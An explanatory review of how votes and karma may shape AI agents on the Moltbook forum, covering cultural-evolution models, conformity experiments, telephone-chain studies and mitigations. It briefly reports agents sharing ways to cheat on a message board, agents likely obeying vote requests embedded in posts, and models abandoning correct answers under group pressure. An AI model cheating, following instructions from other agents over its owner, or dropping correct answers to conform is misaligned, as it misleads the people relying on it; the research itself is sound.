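Such simulations are good evidence about agents on a forum only if those agents resemble the simulated ones. Larooij and Törnberg gave every agent a political identity and a supply of news to react to. A typical OpenClaw agent has instructions about its owner's calendar or code, and the posts that did best in Moltbook's first month were about life as an AI agent. If such a forum divides into camps, the split may have little to do with human politics. Hashemi and Macy found that agents on Chirper.ai were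 split over humans themselves, with their average opinions of humans clustering at strongly positive and strongly negative.

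## What does the study of cultural evolution predict?

Researchers in cultural evolution study how ideas, habits and ways of speaking change as people learn them from one another. Their work suggests that votes can spread a style among AI agents only if the agents copy it fairly faithfully. It also suggests that posts can become more alike even without votes, because each agent that rewrites a text makes it more like what its underlying model tends to write.

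### Variation, transmission and selection

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) lists three conditions under which culture evolves: ideas or behaviours must differ (variation), individuals must pass them on (transmission), and some must be more likely to spread than others (selection). Moltbook meets all three to some degree, since its agents have different personas, read one another's posts, and see some posts more than others.

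Transmission is probably the weakest of the three there. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) found that the median account's visible activity in the first twelve days lasted under three minutes, which leaves almost no time to learn from other agents. The sample contained about 20,000 posts, a small part of the total, so the true median is probably longer.

Researchers usually distinguish three *transmission biases* in how people copy one another. Two of them are *content bias*, a tendency to copy some kinds of content more than others regardless of who wrote it, and *prestige bias*, a tendency to copy sources with high standing. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes a related model in which copiers judge possible role models by an indirect sign of success, and karma could be such a sign. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission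 of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had people pass on a creation story told in a high- or low-prestige accent. Both the accent and the content affected what they passed on.

*Conformity bias* means copying the majority more often than its share of the population would predict. If 60% of posts are in one style, a new agent that picks that style 60% of the time may just be copying posts at random, but one that picks it 70% of the time is conforming.

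Votes could be involved in all three biases. A score shows how many others approved, which can trigger conformity, and an author's karma can trigger prestige bias. Agents with a content bias may upvote and imitate the same posts without looking at either number.

### Selection and transformation

The Price equation, named after the scientist George Price, splits any change in a population into two parts. In the form that *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies to human groups, it is

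Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

On a forum, z could be 1 for a confessional essay and 0 for a coding tip, so the average z̄ is the share of essays. For each post, w is the number of new posts that agents model on it, divided by the average number, and Δz is how much the average z of those new posts differs from the post's own z. The first term measures selection and is positive if agents copy essays more often than tips. The second term measures transformation, the change that happens during copying.

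Suppose a forum has 50 essays and 50 tips, and agents write 100 new posts, each imitating an old one. The essays have more upvotes, so 60 of the new posts imitate essays. But the language model behind the agents is biased towards tips, so 30% of the attempted essays turn out as tips, while only 5% of the attempted tips turn out as essays.

| Original posts | New posts modelled on them | New posts that turn out as essays |
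|---|---|---|
| 50 essays | 60 | 42 |
| 50 coding tips | 40 | 2 |

Here w is 1.2 for essays and 0.8 for tips. The selection term is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10, because essays were half of the old posts but 60% of what agents copied. The transformation term is

0.5 · 1.2 · (−0.30) + 0.5 · 0.8 · (+0.05) = −0.16

The sum is −0.06, so essays fall from 50% of posts to 44% even though agents approve of them more.

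If agents keep copying essays one and a half times as often as tips, and keep making the same errors, the share of essays settles at about 32%. It would settle at 14% if agents ignored the votes, and at 100% if they still favored essays but copied without errors. Votes more than double the final share of essays in this example, but most posts still end up as tips. The theorem about retraining on picked samples assumes that each new model matches the selected data perfectly, so it leaves out the effect of copying errors.

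Human culture may depend heavily on the second term. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) uses the equation to argue that traditions that look well designed may owe more to biases in transmission than to selection.

The Price equation holds for any data by definition, so it can't predict anything by itself. To apply it to Moltbook, researchers would need to know which old post, if any, each new post imitates. The public datasets contain votes and text but not this information. A rise in confessional essays could therefore come from peer approval, the models' own habits, or both.

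### Retelling without votes

Experimenters can study transformation alone by leaving votes out. In a *transmission chain*, each participant retells a text received from the previous one, as in the game of telephone. Human chains preserve negative information better than positive, social information better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that don't, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had a language model summarize the same kind of material and found many of the same biases, including one towards information about threats. If agents on a forum have these biases, their summaries of a post are more likely to keep a complaint than a compliment.

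Longer chains can show where a text ends up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, starting from 20 human-written texts. Every agent in a chain had the same instruction, either to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of every version.

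They then fitted a line that predicts a property of the last text from its value in the first:

final = I + s · initial

If each further 50 steps change the text by the same rule, and s is between −1 and 1, the property approaches I / (1 − s) from any starting value. Perez and colleagues call this value an *attractor* and define its strength as 1 − s. For example, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, the attractor is 500 characters. After 50 steps, a text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 600 and a text of 100 grows to 420. After another 50 steps, they have 520 and 484 characters.

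Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. That result is weak on its own, since an s only slightly below 1 is enough to count as an attractor. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. Attractors were also stronger when agents had more freedom, so they were weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text.

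The attractors differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Results after one step often predicted the outcome poorly. For example, when the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but more toxic after nine steps.

An agent that reads a feed and then writes its own post is doing something closer to taking inspiration than to rephrasing, so the pull on Moltbook could be fairly strong. This pull could explain some of what looks like a response to approval, such as the slightly more similar wording that Usman and Williamson found with a ranked feed. But agents on a forum have different personas and read many posts by different authors, which should preserve more variety than a chain in which every agent has the same instructions and reads a single text.

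Human learners also produce such convergence. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews experiments in which unpredictable variation disappeared from invented languages as one learner after another picked them up, although each learner had only a weak preference for regularity. Specific behaviours can also spread without votes. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways to cheat.

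### The same selection rule with different models

Vallinder and Hughes tested selection and transformation together. Twelve agents, all on the same model, played a 12-round game. In each round, the software paired them up, and one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. All agents get richer if they all give, but each does best by keeping its own resources while the others give. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, along with some history of earlier partners.

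After the game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, modified them to create their own, and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

Under the same rule for which agents survived, cooperation rose on average over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

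Selection explains some of the difference. It increasingly favoured generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but in only two of the GPT-4o run, probably because Claude's strategies were better at withholding donations from agents that didn't give. Transformation may explain some of the rest. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from one run per model, and suggest testing the explanation by placing new agents in a fixed group.

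Small differences in how much agents give at the start may also matter. In the two Claude runs where cooperation failed, agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the three where it succeeded. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

One strategy from Claude's tenth generation included a rule to raise donations in the last 14% of rounds. Agents never knew how many rounds remained, so the rule could have no effect, yet the strategy containing it descended from successful ones.

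The models are old, and the prompt told agents to maximize their resources and said that the best half would survive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model's habits can change the result of selection than that agents on a forum would become more or less generous.

### Conventions that no agent preferred

A group can also settle on something its members had no preference for. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds but did not know it belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter.

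Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no significant preference on their first turn. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time with an empty memory, 48.7% in the second round, and 56.3% in the third.

The bias came from how the model responded to its own history. An agent that had played M and then Q, without matching either time, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next in only 45%. Differences like this gave M an early lead, which grew because agents that had matched on a letter nearly always played it again.

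So a developer can find no preference in a model's first answers, yet thousands of copies of that model can still come to favour one option once they interact. Testing which of two posts an isolated agent prefers may therefore not predict which style gets the most votes on a forum.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% of the group (one agent in 48) and 67%, depending on the model and on whether the established letter was the one the group would normally favour. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups that started on the less favoured letter switched without any such agents. Experiments with people have found a threshold of around 25%.

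Agents in this game earned points for matching, so they had an explicit reason to adopt what others used. An agent on Moltbook that writes in an unusual style may lose some upvotes, but nothing else.

### Conformity to wrong answers

Agents also follow majorities without earning points for it. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. They showed each of 12 open-weight models a reference colour and asked which of two squares matched it, using only images that the model always got right on its own. They then told the model that other participants had already given the wrong answer.

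With most models, the chance of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of these participants grew to ten, in some cases to nearly 100%. People's error rate levels off at 30% to 40% after three or four participants. The models conformed more on harder images, and most also conformed more when told that others would see their answer. Moltbook's public interface shows vote totals but not who voted, so the pressure of being seen should affect comments more than votes.

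Conformity fell sharply when 20% of the other participants disagreed by giving the correct answer, and almost disappeared when half did. Agents on Moltbook rarely downvote, so its scores rarely show disagreement.

Models also conformed about 15% more on average when the answers came from people with authority, such as scientists or judges, and less when they came from chatbots. They conformed more to members of their own group than to outsiders, by up to 60%, even when only an arbitrary letter defined the group. An agent on Moltbook reads posts by other AI agents, which are both chatbots and members of its own group, so these two effects would work against each other.

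Other models have conformed less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that could usually solve the tasks alone conformed in 10.4% of cases, compared with 32% for Asch's participants. Each model tended to conform most on the hardest tasks. Whether a post deserves an upvote has no correct answer, so agents could conform more when voting than tests with correct answers suggest.

A group can also appear to approve of something that most of its members reject. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes discussions in which 80% of the agents privately opposed a position that seemed to have support. Many went along with it, and afterwards agents underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a statement that others seemed supportive lowered conformity by only 3.2 points on average, and removing an instruction to fit in lowered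 it by about 14, so most of the effect came from watching the conversation.

### When a group is stuck against its own preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how conformity affects a whole group. They used nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly political but also including cats versus dogs. In their main simulations, 50 agents running on the same model each held one of two opinions. At each step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' opinions, and asked which of the two it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous opinion.

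Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if all agents support the second opinion to +1 if all support the first. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picked the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β · (m + h))]

where h is the model's own leaning and β is how strongly it follows the majority. When h is zero and the group is nearly evenly split, a β above 1 means that agents follow the majority more than in proportion to its size, which is conformity bias.

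Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will probably settle on it. But if nearly all agents start with the second opinion, conformity outweighs their own leaning toward the first, and about 94% of the group stays with the second. With β at 2, the group would switch to the first opinion if h were above about 0.27.

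De Marzo and colleagues found that groups can get stuck like this on over 60% of opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. When Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first if they started evenly split. When 90% of them started with the second, the group stayed with it in virtually all runs. They always chose renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split.

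Temporarily adding agents that always support one opinion can have a lasting effect on a group. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to the 50 ordinary ones, then removed them, and the group kept the new opinion. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs, adding a number equal to less than 10% of the group was enough.

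"Misalignment" here means that a group ends up against its usual preference, which may or may not be the one people would want. Agents could only pick a side and saw no arguments, so they had almost no information besides the list of opinions. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, which probably increased conformity. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow majorities more closely, the opposite of the result in the song-market experiment. The difference in tasks may explain the opposite results, but nobody has tested both tasks on the same models.

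The experiment has no votes, but it suggests how they could matter. Agents respond to the balance of opinion they see, which can differ from the true balance. If a forum is evenly divided and the five top posts all take one side, an agent that reads only those posts sees a unanimous group. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can appear larger than it is if it is more active, uses bots or is promoted by an algorithm. Ranking posts by votes could therefore move a group to one side when it would have stayed evenly divided, or settled on the other side, if agents had seen a random sample of posts.

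### Requests to vote, join or repost

Some posts, most clearly the "Karma for Karma" posts, contain a request to help them spread. Such a request can increase the number of copies even if no agent likes the text. Language models may be especially likely to comply, because developers train them to follow instructions and a post enters the same context window as the owner's instructions.

However, a request for an upvote helps only the post that contains it. The request keeps spreading only if that post leads readers to repeat it in their own posts. If each post with the request prompts 0.8 new ones on average, 100 posts lead to 80, then 64, and the request dies out. If each prompts 1.2, the number of posts grows until no new readers are left.

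Two religions on Moltbook illustrate the difference. Astral Codex Ten describes one called Emergence, whose founder replied to hundreds of posts with requests to join. These requests came mostly from one account, so they are weak evidence that readers passed them on. Crustafarianism seems better suited to spreading from agent to agent. The first 64 agents to join became prophets, who could write verses of scripture. The limit gave agents a reason to join early, and joining led them to produce more text about the religion. After three days, both religions had dozens or hundreds of followers, while most other projects on the site had at most one or two supporters besides their founder.

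Other content spreads because somebody pays for it. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its owner's project and post about it, and at least one agent seems to have collected the money. The many near-identical posts for minting tokens follow a template that earns the agent a token, so agents have a reason to copy it even if nobody upvotes it.

An idea can also spread through agents' memory. An agent that reminded its owner of prayer times wrote about the Islamic distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (doing good in order to be seen). Eudaemon, one of the site's best-known agents, adopted the distinction and began mentioning it everywhere. Astral Codex Ten suspects that a messaging app kept the idea permanently in Eudaemon's prompt. If so, this idea about the dangers of seeking approval lasted because of a technical feature, not because agents approved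 of it.

Very little is known about what owners tell their agents to do. The blogger searched Twitter for prompts that people had used on Moltbook and found only a few, mostly variants of "go viral" or "post something provocative". He guesses that Crustafarianism and Emergence lasted because of human guidance or a fixed prompt to keep working on them. But the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism wrote, in a post that ForkLog reproduced, that the agent built the religion while he slept and that he woke up to 43 prophets. Li found hints of human prompting in posting times, but Price and colleagues conclude that public data isn't enough to determine how much of the activity came from people.

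This uncertainty also makes it harder to interpret posts that seem designed to win votes. An agent with the prompt "go viral" tries to win approval before it has seen any scores, so its posts may look like the result of many rounds of selection even though they come directly from an instruction. To tell the two apart, researchers would need the owners' prompts and the agents' session logs, few of which are public.

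## What weakens the effect of peer approval?

Platforms can weaken the effect of agents' votes by changing the feed, owners by changing their agents' instructions, and developers by changing the training data. Researchers have tested few of these measures on agents that vote for one another.

### Hiding counts and changing the feed

Hiding the counts is the best-supported way to weaken the effect. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.45 when agents saw no counts, 0.71 when they saw counts beside randomly ordered titles, and 0.79 when the titles were sorted by count. Random order therefore removed only about a quarter of the inequality that sorted counts had added. It also reduced divergence from the models' independent judgement by about 40% on average, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

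Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence by a similar amount, and did so for all 13 models. But it made the outcome only slightly more predictable. The share of recommendations that would have to change for one world to match another fell from about 57% to 48%, compared with 4% when agents saw no counts.

Hiding the numbers may do little if the feed still favours popular posts. Larooij and Törnberg tried hiding them, along with five other changes, on their simulated platform and ran each test five times.

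| Change | Followers of the most-followed agent | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show newest posts instead of popular ones | 56 | Partisan agents gained a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable change in partisan advantage or sorting by party |
| Boost posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Smaller partisan advantage, but attention slightly more unequal overall |
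| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | More follows and reposts |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Showing the newest posts reduced inequality the most, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts was the only change that clearly weakened the link between partisanship and influence, and it lowered the share of follows within a party from about 92% to 87%. It replaced popularity with a classifier's score, which concentrated attention on the few posts that scored well.

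Hiding the counts made agents less selective, because they had been using follower numbers to judge whom to follow. The popular posts stayed in the feed, which probably explains why attention remained so unequal. A platform would therefore need to change the ranking as well as the display to stop early votes from attracting more votes.

Larooij and Törnberg made each change more drastic than a real platform would, so they treat the effects as upper limits. The effects on partisanship also may not apply to a forum where agents mostly discuss being AI agents.

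An owner can protect a single agent without the platform's help by having it request the newest posts and using a short program to delete scores and karma before the model reads them. However, the agent would still read posts by other agents that had imitated popular posts.

### Asking agents to think first

Hashemi and Macy tested a prompt they call Chain of Social Thought, which adds one sentence asking the agent to consider how its post could affect other people's emotions. They asked 500 Chirper.ai agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. The half that got the extra sentence were 43% less willing to do so.

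The sentence is easy to add, but the researchers measured only what agents said they would do, not what they posted afterwards. The agents could also infer from the added sentence which answer the researchers wanted. The sentence is about harm rather than approval, and an agent that thinks about its readers' feelings might write a kinder post or a more flattering one. Asking agents whether they would publish the same text if nobody could vote on it would test the effect of approval more directly.

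Prompts that make agents resist a majority have a clearer drawback. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models by having them answer questions alone, then again after reading that several other models all agreed on a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for facts without offering options.

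They scored six remedies on two measures. *Resistance* is how often a model keeps a correct answer when the group is wrong. *Receptivity* is how often it switches from a wrong answer to the group's correct one. Earlier studies of such remedies had measured only resistance.

Five of the remedies were prompts that asked for an immediate answer, and each improved either resistance or receptivity but worsened the other. On MMLU, a prompt called Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this tradeoff, Hussain and Nielbo wrote another prompt that told the model to judge on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. That prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

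Whether such a prompt helps depends on how often the group is right. Let a be the number of questions that the model gets right and the group gets wrong, and b the number where it is the other way round. Reflection then changes the number of correct answers by about

0.079 · a − 0.153 · b

which is positive only if a is at least 1.9 times b. So the prompt makes sense for an agent that usually knows better than its peers, and would harm one that often needs correcting.

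The sixth remedy, reasoning step by step before answering, did better on some questions. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either. On GPQA, a set of science questions too hard for most of these models, it again raised resistance but lowered receptivity. Reasoning seems to help when it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the group.

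Reasoning may not help much when an agent decides whether to upvote a confessional essay, because there is no correct answer to work out. With a coding tip, the agent could run the code before voting. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools and searches to work better than reasoning alone, but they did not test them. Their models also read other models' answers, not vote counts, so the size of the trade-off could differ on a forum.

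### Limits, authentication and weighted votes

Moltbook's history suggests that checklist items and fixed limits work better than general advice, although the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons. A daily cap on upvotes per account, for example, would restrain agents that upvote everything but would do nothing about a preference that thousands of agents share.

Limits can also fail. After Moltbook introduced arithmetic puzzles in February, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% within a week, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Cryptocurrency content in the main community rose from 15% of posts to 53%. Moltbook loosened its rules on following at the same time, so the puzzles may not have caused the increases, but they didn't prevent them.

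Authenticating votes would deal with forgery, and a database rule that stores at most one vote per account and post would close the timing flaw that people used to inflate karma. Counting one vote per verified owner would also limit a person with several agents to one vote, but linked X accounts can't verify this because one person can open several. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that all but eight of 106,916 linked X accounts had exactly one agent, and they conclude that Moltbook has no bot farms. However, about 71% of these accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median follower count was zero, which is also what one would expect if some people had opened many accounts to register many agents. A stricter identity check would make this harder, but it would reduce privacy and some owners would not bother to join.

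Genuine votes can still be biased, so a platform could give more weight to votes from people or from agents whose past votes agreed with human reviewers. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a forum of agents. The closest evidence is from *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, where moving verified news to prominent positions increased agents' engagement with news more than adding extra news or celebrity endorsements did. If position matters this much, a platform might need people to check only the posts about to reach the top of the feed. But human approval is also biased, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

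### Safeguards in training

Developers can try to keep agents' votes from shaping later models in four main ways: exclude or label text from agent platforms, avoid filtering data by votes, mix in data that people wrote or chose, and penalize distance from the starting model. Researchers have tested versions of the last two in other settings, but no published study has tested any of the four on data shaped by agents' votes.

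Excluding Moltbook should be easy, because its pages and public datasets are identifiable. Copies on other sites are harder to find. A detector for AI-written text might find some of them, and Hashemi and Macy report that a commercial detector recognized Chirper.ai posts more easily over the months. But the models behind those posts are old, and a detector would also remove AI-written text unrelated to votes.

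Exclusion may also achieve less than hoped, since Reddit posts did nearly as much damage as Moltbook posts in the training experiment by Brach and colleagues. Labelling the posts would keep them available for uses such as teaching models to recognize spam. It might also help a model learn the forum's style without adopting it, but this is a guess, since nobody has compared labelled with unlabelled posts.

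A developer who keeps the posts but ignores their votes removes the most direct form of selection. But if a language model filters the posts instead, it may well select the same kinds of posts the agents voted for.

According to a proof by Ferbach and colleagues, mixing in enough human data should keep a model close to that data, but it also limits improvement. A smaller amount may not protect a model against hostile picks, which matters for a forum where people have forged votes.

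Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point holds back good changes along with bad ones, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. Penalizing a specific fault can be more effective. Wei and colleagues more than halved their model's dishonest strategies this way, but the developer has to know about the fault in advance and be able to detect it.

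### Reasons to keep peer approval

Many of these measures would also remove a useful spam filter. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 64% of posts in Moltbook's main community were automated commands for minting tokens. An agent that fetched the 25 newest posts there would have found about 16 such commands on average. Agents rarely upvote or downvote spam, so even a crude ranking by score should hide most of it.

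Agents can also correct one another. When the models Hussain and Nielbo tested answered an MMLU question wrongly and were then shown a group that agreed on the right answer, they switched to it 60% of the time. On SimpleQA, where the models answered only 9% of the questions correctly on their own, they switched 94% of the time. An agent that ignored its peers would miss nearly all of these corrections.

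Dissent seems especially valuable when it is correct. With one correct answer among the wrong ones, models abandoned 15.3% of their correct MMLU answers, down from 22.8%. Devil's Advocate, a remedy that instead added a second wrong answer, brought no reliable improvement. Moltbook could keep its votes and show a well-supported objection beside a popular post, which would give readers a reason to question the votes. Encouraging more downvotes might not help, since readers can downvote a post without explaining what is wrong with it.

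### Assigning votes at random

How much these measures are needed depends on whether an upvote changes what an agent writes next. The two main studies of this question on Moltbook, by Feng and colleagues and in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached opposite conclusions. Both used votes that agents happened to receive, and posts that attract votes differ from other posts in many ways, so the effect of the votes is hard to isolate.

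Assigning votes at random would solve this problem. Researchers would run their own agents on a live platform and toss a coin each time one of them published a post. If the coin landed heads, accounts controlled by the researchers would upvote the post, and otherwise they would leave it alone. The researchers would then measure how similar the agent's next few posts were to that post. If agents respond to approval, the similarity should be higher after heads than after tails. The posts' quality and the author's reputation couldn't explain this difference, because the coin decides which posts get the extra votes.

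The same experiment could show what agents are responding to. Half of the agents could have a routine that includes checking their scores, while the other half could have their scores hidden. An effect only in the first half would suggest that agents react to the number itself. An effect in both would suggest another cause, such as extra comments from agents that saw the post because it was higher in the feed. Some agents should also have permission to edit their persona files, so that a response can last beyond one session.

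*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* shows that the fieldwork is practical, since its 13 agents each completed about 400 sessions in a week. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² posts per group, which is 400 for a difference of 0.2 and 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. Posts by the same agent resemble one another, so the real numbers would be higher, and using many agents would be better than collecting many posts from a few.

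No published study appears to have added random votes on a live platform for agents. Doing so on Moltbook would require the platform's permission, because the extra votes would also affect what other people's agents see. A private forum avoids that problem. Usman and Williamson have released the code for their private forum, and all 448 of their main trials ran on a single graphics card, so adding random votes there would take little computing power. But their agents write short posts for six rounds, and an effect on an agent with memory files and an owner might take weeks to appear.
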